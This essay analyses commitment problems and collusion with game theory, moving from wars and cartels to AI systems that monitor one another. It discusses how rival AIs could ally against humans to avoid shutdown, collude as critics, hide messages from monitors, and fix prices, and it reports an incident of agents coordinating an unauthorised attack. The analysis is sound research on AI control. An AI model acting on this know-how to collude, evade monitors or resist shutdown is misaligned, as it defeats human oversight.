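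If B fights now, it can expect 50, less the cost of the fight. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole 10 this year. Next year A has no reason to leave B more than B could expect to win by fighting, which is at most 0.1 × 90 = 9. Waiting is therefore worth at most 19 to B, so B does better by fighting now if the fight would cost it less than 50 − 19 = 31.

Both would do better to split equally than to fight. If fighting costs each of them 10, each can expect 40 from a fight and 50 from the split. A may sincerely promise B half of the later income, which is 45. But next year A could expect 0.9 × 90 − 10 = 71 from fighting, so it would have a reason to break the promise, and B can work this out today.

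Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) includes it among the reasons rational states fight wars that leave both worse off. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) makes it central and stresses large, rapid shifts in power. The example shows why speed matters. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.6 and then stayed there, waiting could be worth as much as 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 46 to B. B would then gain from fighting only if the fight cost it less than 4.

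Patience, which helps cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, makes this problem worse. The more B values the later years, the more it loses by letting A grow. Threatening to stop cooperating doesn't help B either, because once A has grown, it can take B's share by force.

A could keep the peace by giving B something now that A can't take back later. If fighting costs B 10, B needs at least 40 to refrain from it. The shared income can guarantee B no more than 19, so A would have to find the other 21 elsewhere. A could also delay its own growth, if B could verify the delay.

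Cartels face milder versions of the problem. Before the First World War, German bromine producers and the American company Dow Chemical divided up the world's markets. Once the war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow, and Dow began to sell in the regions reserved for them.

A member that is close to bankruptcy is also a danger to a cartel. It needs money at once, and it can't be deterred by the loss of future profits it may not survive to earn. Levenstein and Suslow also cite the economists Fershtman and Pakes, who argue that the stronger members may prefer to undercut such a firm and drive it out of business sooner. Among the convicted cartels with financial data, the risk of ending without prior action by the authorities was about 3.4 times as high in years when some member earned too little to cover its interest payments. General interest rates made no detectable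 difference.

### Allies who want the same prize

The commitment problem is most severe when an alliance exists to win something only one member can keep. For example, two rebel leaders who each want the throne may join forces to overthrow the king. Suppose they succeed with probability 0.6, and each then has an even chance of defeating the other and taking everything. The alliance is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the prize to each leader, so each gains by joining if the alternative is worth less.

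Neither rebel has to trust the other for the alliance to work, because the 0.3 already allows for the betrayal. Joining is still better than acting alone with a 0.2 probability of success and no rival afterwards. But if the final struggle destroyed a third of the prize, the alliance would be worth only 0.2, the same as going alone.

Unequal strength may stop the alliance from forming. If one leader expects to win the final struggle with probability 0.8, the alliance is worth 0.48 to that leader and 0.12 to the other, so the weaker leader would rather act alone. The stronger leader would willingly promise the weaker one a larger share, but would have no reason to keep the promise after the victory.

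Both allies already know that victory will end the alliance. Unlike a known last round in the prisoner's dilemma, this need not undo their cooperation from the start, because an ally that helps also raises its own chance of getting the prize. If one ally stopped helping and the joint effort's probability of success fell to 0.1, that ally's expected share would fall from 0.3 to 0.05. It therefore has a reason to keep helping even if it is certain that the two will fight afterwards.

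An ally may hold back, though, because it will need its strength later. Suppose the chance of joint success falls from 0.6 to 0.5 if one ally holds back and to 0.4 if both do. If only one ally holds back, it wins the final struggle with probability 0.7. The expected shares of the prize are then as follows, with A's first.

| | B helps fully | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps fully** | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.35 |
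| **A holds back** | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both hold back. Because they distrust each other, each gets a third less from the alliance than they could have. They will still form it if each would get less than 0.2 without it.

The Western powers and the Soviet Union had little trust in each other during the Second World War, but they cooperated long enough to defeat Germany. They became open rivals within a few years of its defeat.

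### AI systems with opposed goals

Some people who work on AI safety hope to protect humans by turning powerful AI systems against each other. If developers can't be sure that any of their systems has the right goals, they could at least give the systems different goals, have them watch one another and reward each for exposing the others. On this view, the systems would have no loyalty to each other, and any two with far-reaching ambitions would be bound to come into conflict because each wants control of the same resources. They would form a coalition only out of necessity, and it would end when one grew strong enough to overpower the other.

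Critics accept that the AI systems would be rivals but argue that they could still ally against humans, because their conflict is not constant-sum. In a constant-sum conflict, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so one can gain only what the other loses. Suppose each of two AIs values its own control of the world's resources at 1 and everything else at 0. If either AI wins, the payoffs add up to 1. If humans switch both of them off, the payoffs add up to 0. Both AIs can therefore gain by avoiding a shutdown, even though they disagree completely about what should happen next.

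How much each AI dislikes the other's goal can be added to the earlier example. Let human control be worth 0 to an AI, its own victory 1, and the other AI's victory −k. If the two succeed together with probability 0.6 and then have equal chances, the alliance is worth

0.6 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × k) = 0.3 × (1 − k).

If an AI cares only about its own goal and considers the other's victory no worse than human control, k is 0 and the alliance is worth the full 0.3. If it considers the other's victory half as bad as its own would be good, k is 0.5 and the alliance is worth 0.15. The alliance is worth nothing only when k reaches 1, which means the two goals are exact opposites. Goals that merely differ do not produce a large k. If one AI wants to fill the world with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples, each would regard the other's success as a failure, but no worse than being switched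 off.

Developers could try to build two AIs with exactly opposite goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible and making as few as possible. Such goals are easy to write down, but critics doubt that current training methods control an AI's goals well enough to instill them reliably. Two AIs whose goals were only roughly opposed might still both gain from an alliance.

Those who expect the AIs to stop cooperating have a better reply: humans are players too. If humans and the two AIs are three parties competing for control, and only one can win, then the payoffs do add up to the same total in every outcome. Any two could ally against the third, and the payoffs make an alliance between humans and one AI no less likely than an alliance between the two AIs. The situation then resembles the three-player majority game, which has no stable division of the payoff.

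One argument that the AIs would ally first is that they could negotiate with each other much faster than with people. Each exchange gives the parties another chance to protect their interests, so anyone absent from most exchanges is likely to do badly. If humans offer one AI a reward for exposing the other, it can use the offer to demand a larger share from its partner before it answers, and the partner can outbid the humans. The AIs might also hide messages in ordinary text or, some argue, bind themselves to a deal by reading each other's code.

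Humans also have a commitment problem when they promise an AI something for exposing its partner. An AI that accepts loses the ally that made it dangerous, and then has little means of making humans keep their promise. An AI that foresees this may discount the offer heavily, but it has just as much reason to doubt a partner that expects to become stronger.

The argument from speed is weaker where developers control the channels between the systems, and it depends on the AIs being long-lived agents with plans for the distant future. A system that handles one short task, with no memory of earlier ones, has little opportunity to plan a joint takeover and may have no goal that a takeover would serve. Some of the AIs might also partly share human goals, which would make them natural allies. Colonial history, which both camps cite, offers limited comfort, because local peoples who allied with one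 rival empire against another often lost their land anyway.

Both sides can accept that the AIs would probably turn on each other after defeating the humans. But that would come too late to help the humans, since the alliance may last long enough to win even if it is certain to break up afterwards. The prospect of a later struggle protects the humans only if it makes the alliance unattractive to the AIs beforehand. With the numbers above and k at 0, an AI that gave itself only a 0.1 chance of winning the final struggle would value the alliance at 0.06. It would do better to side with the humans if it could count on getting more than that from them.

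## Number of members, their differences and their communication

Every firm that joins a cartel takes a share of the profit, so each of the others has less to lose by cheating. Suppose n firms sell the same product and share a monopoly profit of 1, which gives each 1/n a round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one round and earns 1, after which they all compete forever and earn nothing. In the grim-trigger threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), T is then 1, R is 1/n and P is 0, so the firms can keep colluding when

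δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. If δ is just the chance of another round, a cartel of n firms has to expect at least n rounds in total.

The formula describes the worst case, in which a cheat takes every customer. When products differ, some buyers stay with their usual seller even if another is cheaper. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) models a market of this kind with four sellers. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. If they compete, each earns 0.08. A seller that alone cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, well short of the 0.80 that the four earn together at the monopoly price. Even if the cheat picks the most profitable cut, the threshold is about 0.56, compared with 0.75 in the formula.

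A larger group also has more members who might confess to the authorities. If each member has a 5% chance of confessing in a given year, a pair has a 90% chance of getting through the year without a confession, and a group of ten has a 60% chance.

### Conditions that help or hinder collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the future of technology, has applied this kind of reasoning to AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could safely use AI systems much more capable than themselves, without trusting any single one, by having the systems check each other's answers. In reply to the usual objection, that the systems would cover for one another, he listed five conditions that make such collusion easier or harder. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds a sixth, communication.

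| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|
| Few members | Many members |
| It works even if some refuse | One defector spoils it |
| Members have similar histories and goals | Members have different histories or opposed goals |
| Any two members can communicate freely | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Members decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Members decide once and see little |
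| Everyone knows all this, and knows that the others know | Members lack this shared knowledge |

The top three conditions work together. Suppose five AI critics review a plan, and each would cover up a flaw with probability 0.8. If a single objection stops the plan, the cover-up succeeds only when all five take part, which happens 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the majority decides, three colluders are enough, and the cover-up succeeds 94% of the time. Both figures assume that the critics decide independently. Similarity can cancel much of the protection that numbers provide, because five copies of one model would tend to give the same answer, and the cover-up would then succeed close to 80% of the time under either rule.

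Letting any critic block a plan also stops some good plans. If each of five independent critics wrongly objects to 5% of good plans, together they block 23% of them.

Communication lets colluders agree on what to do and clear up misunderstandings, as the sugar refiners did at their meetings. If they make decisions repeatedly and can see what the others decided, they can punish anyone who cheats. Shared knowledge matters because an AI that proposes collusion to another risks being reported. Even two willing AIs may do nothing if neither knows that the other is willing.

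Drexler claims that developers would choose most of the conditions that hinder cooperation anyway, for practical reasons. Competing systems produce better proposals, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Each system needs only the information relevant to its task. A fixed model that keeps no memory between problems gives more stable results, and it has no way to reward or punish past behaviour. Drexler adds that systems that could infer one another's existence would also infer that some of the others were adversarial critics, and would conclude that deception was risky. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disputes this, arguing that such systems could predict one another's choices.

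The claim seems stronger for systems that answer separate questions than for agents that work together for days, because those agents need memory and some way to share their work, which are two of the conditions that help collusion. Erasing memory also does not prevent cooperation that doesn't depend on punishment. In the checking game that Luo and colleagues studied, for example, each agent does best to approve the other's work even in a single episode.

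### Pricing agents with different goals and information

Drexler's argument is theoretical, but pricing experiments can test parts of it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents built on an open language model from DeepSeek set prices repeatedly in the same kind of market as Lee's. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits, and usually its rivals' prices, for up to 100 past rounds, but was not told how demand depended on price. Each prompt contained an instruction to maximize discounted profit and a δ of 0.95 for patient agents or 0 for impatient ones.

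With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. A run ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. The table shows averages over ten runs of each kind. Where prices never settled, it gives the lowest price any seller charged in the last round.

| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
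| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| With a Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | never |
| With a Q-learner that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% | never |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | never |
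| A large and a small model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |

Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one weakened collusion, though less than theory predicts. An agent with a δ of 0 has no reason to give up profit today, and its partner should foresee this, so the price should fall to $1.47. Instead, in a typical run, the patient agent settled at about $1.65 and the impatient one at about $1.60.

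The result for unequal data fits the theory better. Suppose a victim notices cheating only with probability ρ. Cheating once still gains T − R, but the punishment follows only in a share ρ of cases, and the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + ρ(R − P)).

With payoffs of 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the probability that the victim notices cheating in a given round. It rises from 0.5 when the victim always notices to 0.8 when it notices a quarter of the time. The member with an incentive to cheat is therefore the one whose partner sees little. In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The rival noticed that this agent never reacted and undercut it at $1.55. The undercut agent could have suspected a price cut from its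 own falling sales, but it did not respond.

When paired with a Q-learner, the language model tried to keep its price steady, and its written reasoning referred to fostering cooperation. The Q-learner kept switching between prices, and the language model lowered its own price toward the Q-learner's. Keppo and colleagues suggest that encouraging firms to use different kinds of algorithm could make collusion harder.

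The results for larger groups are more complicated than they look. Keppo and colleagues measure every price against $1.47, but competition should push prices lower when there are more sellers. Their demand formula gives these benchmarks:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% |
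| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% |

Three agents reached exactly the monopoly price, so adding a third seller made customers worse off, even allowing for the wider choice of products. The monopoly price happened to be a round number, which may have helped all three settle on it. Four agents charged as much above the competitive level as two did. Five never settled on a price, but even their lowest was 15% above the competitive level.

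The agents' written reasoning suggests that the larger groups did worse because their members doubted one another. Three agents wrote confidently about matching one another, while five wrote about the danger that somebody would undercut them. Impatience does not explain the difference, since the formula at the start of this section allows a cartel of up to 20 firms at a δ of 0.95. People in repeated prisoner's dilemmas also often fail to cooperate even when δ is high enough, because they cannot be sure of their partners.

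Pairing a large model with a small one barely lowered the price. In a typical run, the large model kept its price fairly steady and the small one learned to follow it. The pair took more than twice as long to settle as two large models did. This is only a limited test of Drexler's third condition. The two models differ in size but come from the same developer and had the same instructions, so they share much of their history and all of their goals.

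Keppo and colleagues repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs of each kind. Two patient agents charged $2.31, a patient and an impatient one $2.00, and a pair with unequal data $2.09. The two patient agents again charged the most, but their price was well above the monopoly price. At $2.31 each seller earns 0.24 a round, hardly more than the 0.22 it would earn by competing, while at $2.00 each earns 0.33. The mixed pairs therefore probably earned more from colluding than the two patient agents did.

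An instruction to avoid collusion had a larger effect than most of these differences. It lowered the price to about $1.04, close to cost, for the two patient agents, and to $1.44 for the pair with unequal data. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add such an instruction, and an outsider would find it hard to check whether the firm had done so.

### Models from different companies

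Lee's experiment fills the four-seller market with different combinations of the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Each combination gets 20 runs of 200 rounds. The sellers cannot talk to one another. On Lee's scale, 0% is the profit from competition and 100% is the profit from a perfect cartel.

Four Claude sellers reached 79%, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers scored −15% because their average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price, drove customers away, not because they were competing. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the unmixed markets for the same models.

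| Mixed market | Mixed | Unmixed average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

Diversity did not reliably prevent collusion. Some mixtures of models colluded more than the same models did in unmixed markets, and across all the runs the difference between mixed and unmixed markets was not statistically significant. Only the market with four different models was clearly less collusive, but after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons, that result was significant on only one of two tests. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

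The opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, whatever the market. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models nearly stopped reacting. When a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, it lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller did so 18% of the time. Markets with Gemini therefore started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher prices.

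Punishment therefore does little to keep these prices high, and the seller that does most to raise them profits least. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and reached 87% on the profit scale, while the Gemini sellers reached 59%. The high prices seem to survive because Gemini doesn't cut its price to increase its own profit. If it did, the arrangement might break down.

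GPT had a different effect, because its price kept drifting and the others kept responding. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without GPT, but in only 11 of the 100 runs with it. One unpredictable kind of member can keep an arrangement from settling, which fits Drexler's point about defectors. But prices can be high even when they don't settle. Gemini and GPT together charged an average of 2.06, about the monopoly price.

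These were the cheapest versions of each model, with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, so the ranking may not hold for stronger ones. The experiment also mixed models from the start, so it didn't test the effect of replacing one member of a pair that already colludes.

Some evidence on similarity between agents comes from a real market. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which profit margins rose where both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. As Lee points out, this compares having an algorithm with not having one. It doesn't show what happens when two stations use different algorithms.

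### Common habits and private channels

Similar models may collude more easily because they can guess each other's choices without talking. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this in games that reward players for coordinating. In two of them, Amsterdam and Nottingham, models coordinated better with others from the same family, such as different versions of Meta's Llama. In Nottingham, people still did better than the models.

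Agreement does not help the members, though, if they agree on something unprofitable. All four sellers in Lee's Gemini markets opened at a price of 3.00, and in four of the 20 runs they stayed there. In those four runs, each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, and the models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

When agents can talk, they don't have to rely on shared habits. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents that schedule hospital patients, divide up software tasks or arrange meetings. The agents on a team have a common goal and discuss their plans on a public channel before they act. In the main experiment, two agents also get a private channel but are not told to collude.

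Nakamura and colleagues measure collusion in two ways. First, they calculate how much more each agent could have earned by acting differently while the other agents' actions stayed the same. The pair has an advantage over the rest of the team if this shortfall is smaller for the pair than for the others. Second, a language model reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, but the score for messages rose by a point or more in only two. When the pair was prompted to maximize its joint reward, both counts were 15.

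The first of these results is weak evidence by itself. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more of the 19 would go up about a third of the time. The chance of 15 or more going up is about 1%. The private channel also gave the pair more room to plan, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In one message, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. Such planning is ordinary cooperation if it doesn't harm the others or break a rule.

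The agents' writing was a poor guide to their actions. Some pairs planned to collude and then mostly acted as they should have, while others gained an advantage without suspicious messages. This is a problem for studies that judge collusion from text. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a language model to rate signs of coordination in each seller's reasoning in every round of a simulated market, including strategies that the seller only considered. Such a rating can show that an agent thought about collusion, but an overseer also has to check prices and sales to know whether the agent acted on it.

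A member's role can matter more than the number of members. In the hospital task, one agent controls the supplies that every department needs. Pairs that included this agent usually achieved the goal in their prompts, whether that was to quietly favour themselves or to damage the whole system. Pairs of ordinary departments often failed because they had fewer ways to affect the result.

Nakamura and colleagues report that reading the private channel reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims against independent information. Cutting channels could be less helpful than Drexler's list suggests, because honest agents need them too. In the meeting task, the researchers had some agents spread false claims that others were unavailable. When each liar made claims about a different agent, the claims often failed to spread in networks where every agent was at most two steps from any other, because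 the honest agents could compare what they had heard.

Limits on communication also have to work in practice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Drexler's list, their large number and isolation should have made cooperation difficult. But the attack did not need all of them, so the roughly 500 that stayed out could not stop it just by refusing to take part.

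## Agents that can read or predict one another

An agent in its last round has nothing more to lose by cheating, so neither punishment nor later payments can hold it to an agreement. Thomas Hobbes took up a similar problem in *Leviathan* (1651), where he imagined a "Foole" who sees nothing unreasonable in breaking a promise whenever he gains by it. In the hardest case, the other party has already done its part, so the Foole has what he wanted and would only lose by keeping his word.

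Hobbes replied that nobody is safe alone, and that allies will accept or keep a man who breaks his word only if they misjudge him. The Foole can't reasonably count on their mistake, and getting away with it once through luck would not make his choice sensible. This argument is close to Telser's test, because the Foole risks losing the later benefits of the alliance. It also has the same gap, since the Foole has little reason to keep his word if nobody would find out or if he will need no allies after today.

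### Being disposed to keep one's word

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to close this gap in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He assumed that people can see, at least roughly, how others are disposed to act, not only what they have done so far. Others then won't cooperate with someone who would cheat whenever it benefits him, so he loses out before he has cheated anybody.

Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer does whatever benefits it most in each situation, so it defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, even if it could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else.

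Whether constrained or straightforward maximizers do better depends on how well people judge each other. An agent's payoff is 1 for cheating a cooperator, 0 for being cheated, c when both agents cooperate and n when neither does. Constrained maximizers make up a share r of the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. A straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one exploits it with probability q. In all other cases, neither agent cooperates.

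A constrained maximizer can then expect

n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn,

and a straightforward one can expect

n + rq(1 − n).

The first is larger when

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/(r(c − n)).

In Gauthier's example, n is 1/3, c is 2/3 and half the population is constrained. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If p is 80% and q is 20%, the ratio is 4, and constrained maximizers earn 0.43 on average, while straightforward maximizers earn 0.40. If q rises to 30%, the ratio falls to 2.7 and straightforward maximizers earn more, with 0.43 against 0.42. With this report's usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio must exceed 2.5.

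The required ratio also depends on how common constrained maximizers are. In Gauthier's example it is 1 + 1/r, where r is the fraction of people who are constrained, so it is 11 if one person in ten is constrained and 101 if one in a hundred is. Constraint can be advantageous once it is widespread, but the first few people to adopt it would have to be extremely good judges of character.

Critics object that an act isn't rational just because it follows from a useful disposition. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), discussed a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does while drugged is still irrational. Similarly, an agent may benefit from being disposed to keep promises and still gain by breaking a particular promise once the other side has done its part. Gauthier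 held that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was rational to adopt. The dispute matters less for an agent that can't revise its disposition when it has to act, such as a fixed program.

A more practical difficulty is that the rewards go to those who look constrained. A cheat who can pass for an honest person does better than either of Gauthier's types, so his argument works only if honesty is hard to fake.

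### Emotions as signals

The economist Robert Frank gave a reason why trustworthiness might be hard to fake. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he argued that emotions such as guilt lead people to keep promises that no longer benefit them, because breaking them would feel bad even if nobody found out. This alone would make such people easy to exploit, but emotions also show in the face and voice, partly through muscles that few people can control at will. Others can therefore recognize such people and choose them as partners, while a cheat has to produce the signs without the feeling.

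Frank's account also explains why honest people don't drive out cheats altogether. Suppose a cooperator gets 3 from dealing with another cooperator and 0 from dealing with a cheat. It can give up 0.5 to check people until it finds another cooperator, which leaves it with 2.5. If it doesn't check, it gets 3h on average, where h is the share of cooperators in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while h is below 5/6. Above that share, cooperators stop checking, cheats find victims again, and the number of cheats grows until checking is worthwhile again. The population settles at about 83% cooperators.

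In an experiment published in 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people can predict each other's behavior. Participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, then played a single-round prisoner's dilemma in private and predicted what their partners would do. Their predictions were often wrong, but clearly better than chance. More than half of the players whom a partner expected to defect did so, compared with about a quarter of players overall.

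### Programs that read each other's code

Programs can reveal their dispositions more directly, because other programs can read their code. Suppose two players each submit a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

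In this setting, a very simple program can cooperate by comparing the other program's code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it meets defection and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, because if one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's program defects too.

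But the program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it will defect against a version that differs only by a comment in the code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of other programs to cooperate with, but somebody would have to think of them all in advance.

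A program could instead run the other one to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) solves this with randomness. His program cooperates without simulating in, for example, 5% of games, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, always in cooperation. A program that always defects against it gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of only 1.2.

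Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, no program can exploit it.

Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This isn't obvious, because mutual defection also seems consistent with their code. Let A and B be the two programs, and let P be the statement that both cooperate.

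1. By its code, A cooperates if there is a proof that B cooperates, and B cooperates if there is a proof that A cooperates.
2. A proof of P would prove that each of them cooperates. So if P has a proof, both programs cooperate, and P is true.
3. The programs' own rules of proof are strong enough to establish step 2, that if P has a proof, then P is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that whenever the rules can prove this about a statement, they can also prove the statement itself. So P has a proof.
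5. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

To justify step 4, logicians construct a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. Checking that proof under the same rules gives a proof that L has one. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of P. So if L has a proof, P has one too, and by step 3 P is then true. This reasoning proves that if L has a proof, then P is true, which is what L says. L therefore has a proof, and so does P.

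The result depends on how FairBot's rule is worded. A different program might defect if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate. By the same argument, two of these programs would defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

Unlike programs that look for exact copies, FairBots can cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, and even when their rules of proof differ somewhat. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it could earn 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, a second program from Barasz and colleagues, avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The table shows what each program on the left earns against each program along the top.

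| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Copies only | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Copies only** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In this group, PrudentBot does at least as well as any other program against every opponent except the one that cooperates only with copies of itself. But Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to calling any program of this type the best in general. Unlike Gauthier's constrained maximizer, PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators.

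In theory, FairBot can search through proofs of any length. A version that stops at a fixed length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the underlying logic to such programs.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best language models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about short programs of this kind. But a language model's own behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to prove from them what it will do in a new situation. A player also needs to know that the code it was shown is the code that will run. If an outsider has to guarantee this, the arrangement is no longer fully self-enforcing. Gauthier's condition is less demanding, because it requires only that agents recognize each other often enough.

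### Reasoning from similarity

Two agents that think alike may be able to predict each other without reading anything. Barasz and colleagues trace one argument for cooperating in a single round to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. The argument is that if both players are fully rational and face the same situation, they will reach the same conclusion, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Since mutual cooperation is better, each should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called this reasoning superrationality.

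The argument doesn't require perfect similarity. If the two agents make the same choice with probability s, whatever that choice is, an agent that cooperates can expect a payoff of 3s and one that defects can expect s + 5(1 − s). Cooperating looks better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

In 1983, Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma with 20 friends and acquaintances, using payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each made a single choice that applied against all 19 others, and he told them that they were all in the same position. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Only 56% of the possible pairs of participants made the same choice.

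Critics reply that similarity gives an agent evidence about what its partner will do but no influence over it, so A still earns more by defecting whatever B chooses. Defenders answer that if B is an exact copy of A with the same information, both will make the same choice, so A is choosing between 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Philosophers have the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, depending on what it expects a person to choose. Exchanging code avoids most of the dispute because the code a player submits directly affects what the other program does.

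The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit them if they play badly. A player who can't is like a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly. This objection seems decisive against assuming that strangers think alike, but it is weaker when the players are copies of one AI model and know it.

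Copies that make the same choice may all choose to defect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name.

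The same uniformity can help copies collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each told to maximize its own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched one another's publicly listed prices to the penny.

### Whether smarter AIs would side with each other

Yudkowsky considers twenty AIs, all much more intelligent than people, that would each do better if they all cooperated than if they all defected. He thinks it presumptuous to expect that people could make them defect anyway, since the AIs don't want what people want and may find strategies that nobody foresaw. For example, each AI could simulate a range of AIs that it might be dealing with, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

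On this view, humans would be left out because they can't predict such AIs well enough to make their own cooperation depend on what the AIs will do. Yudkowsky argues that if people did understand AIs that well, they wouldn't need several of them to watch each other, because they could bargain with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

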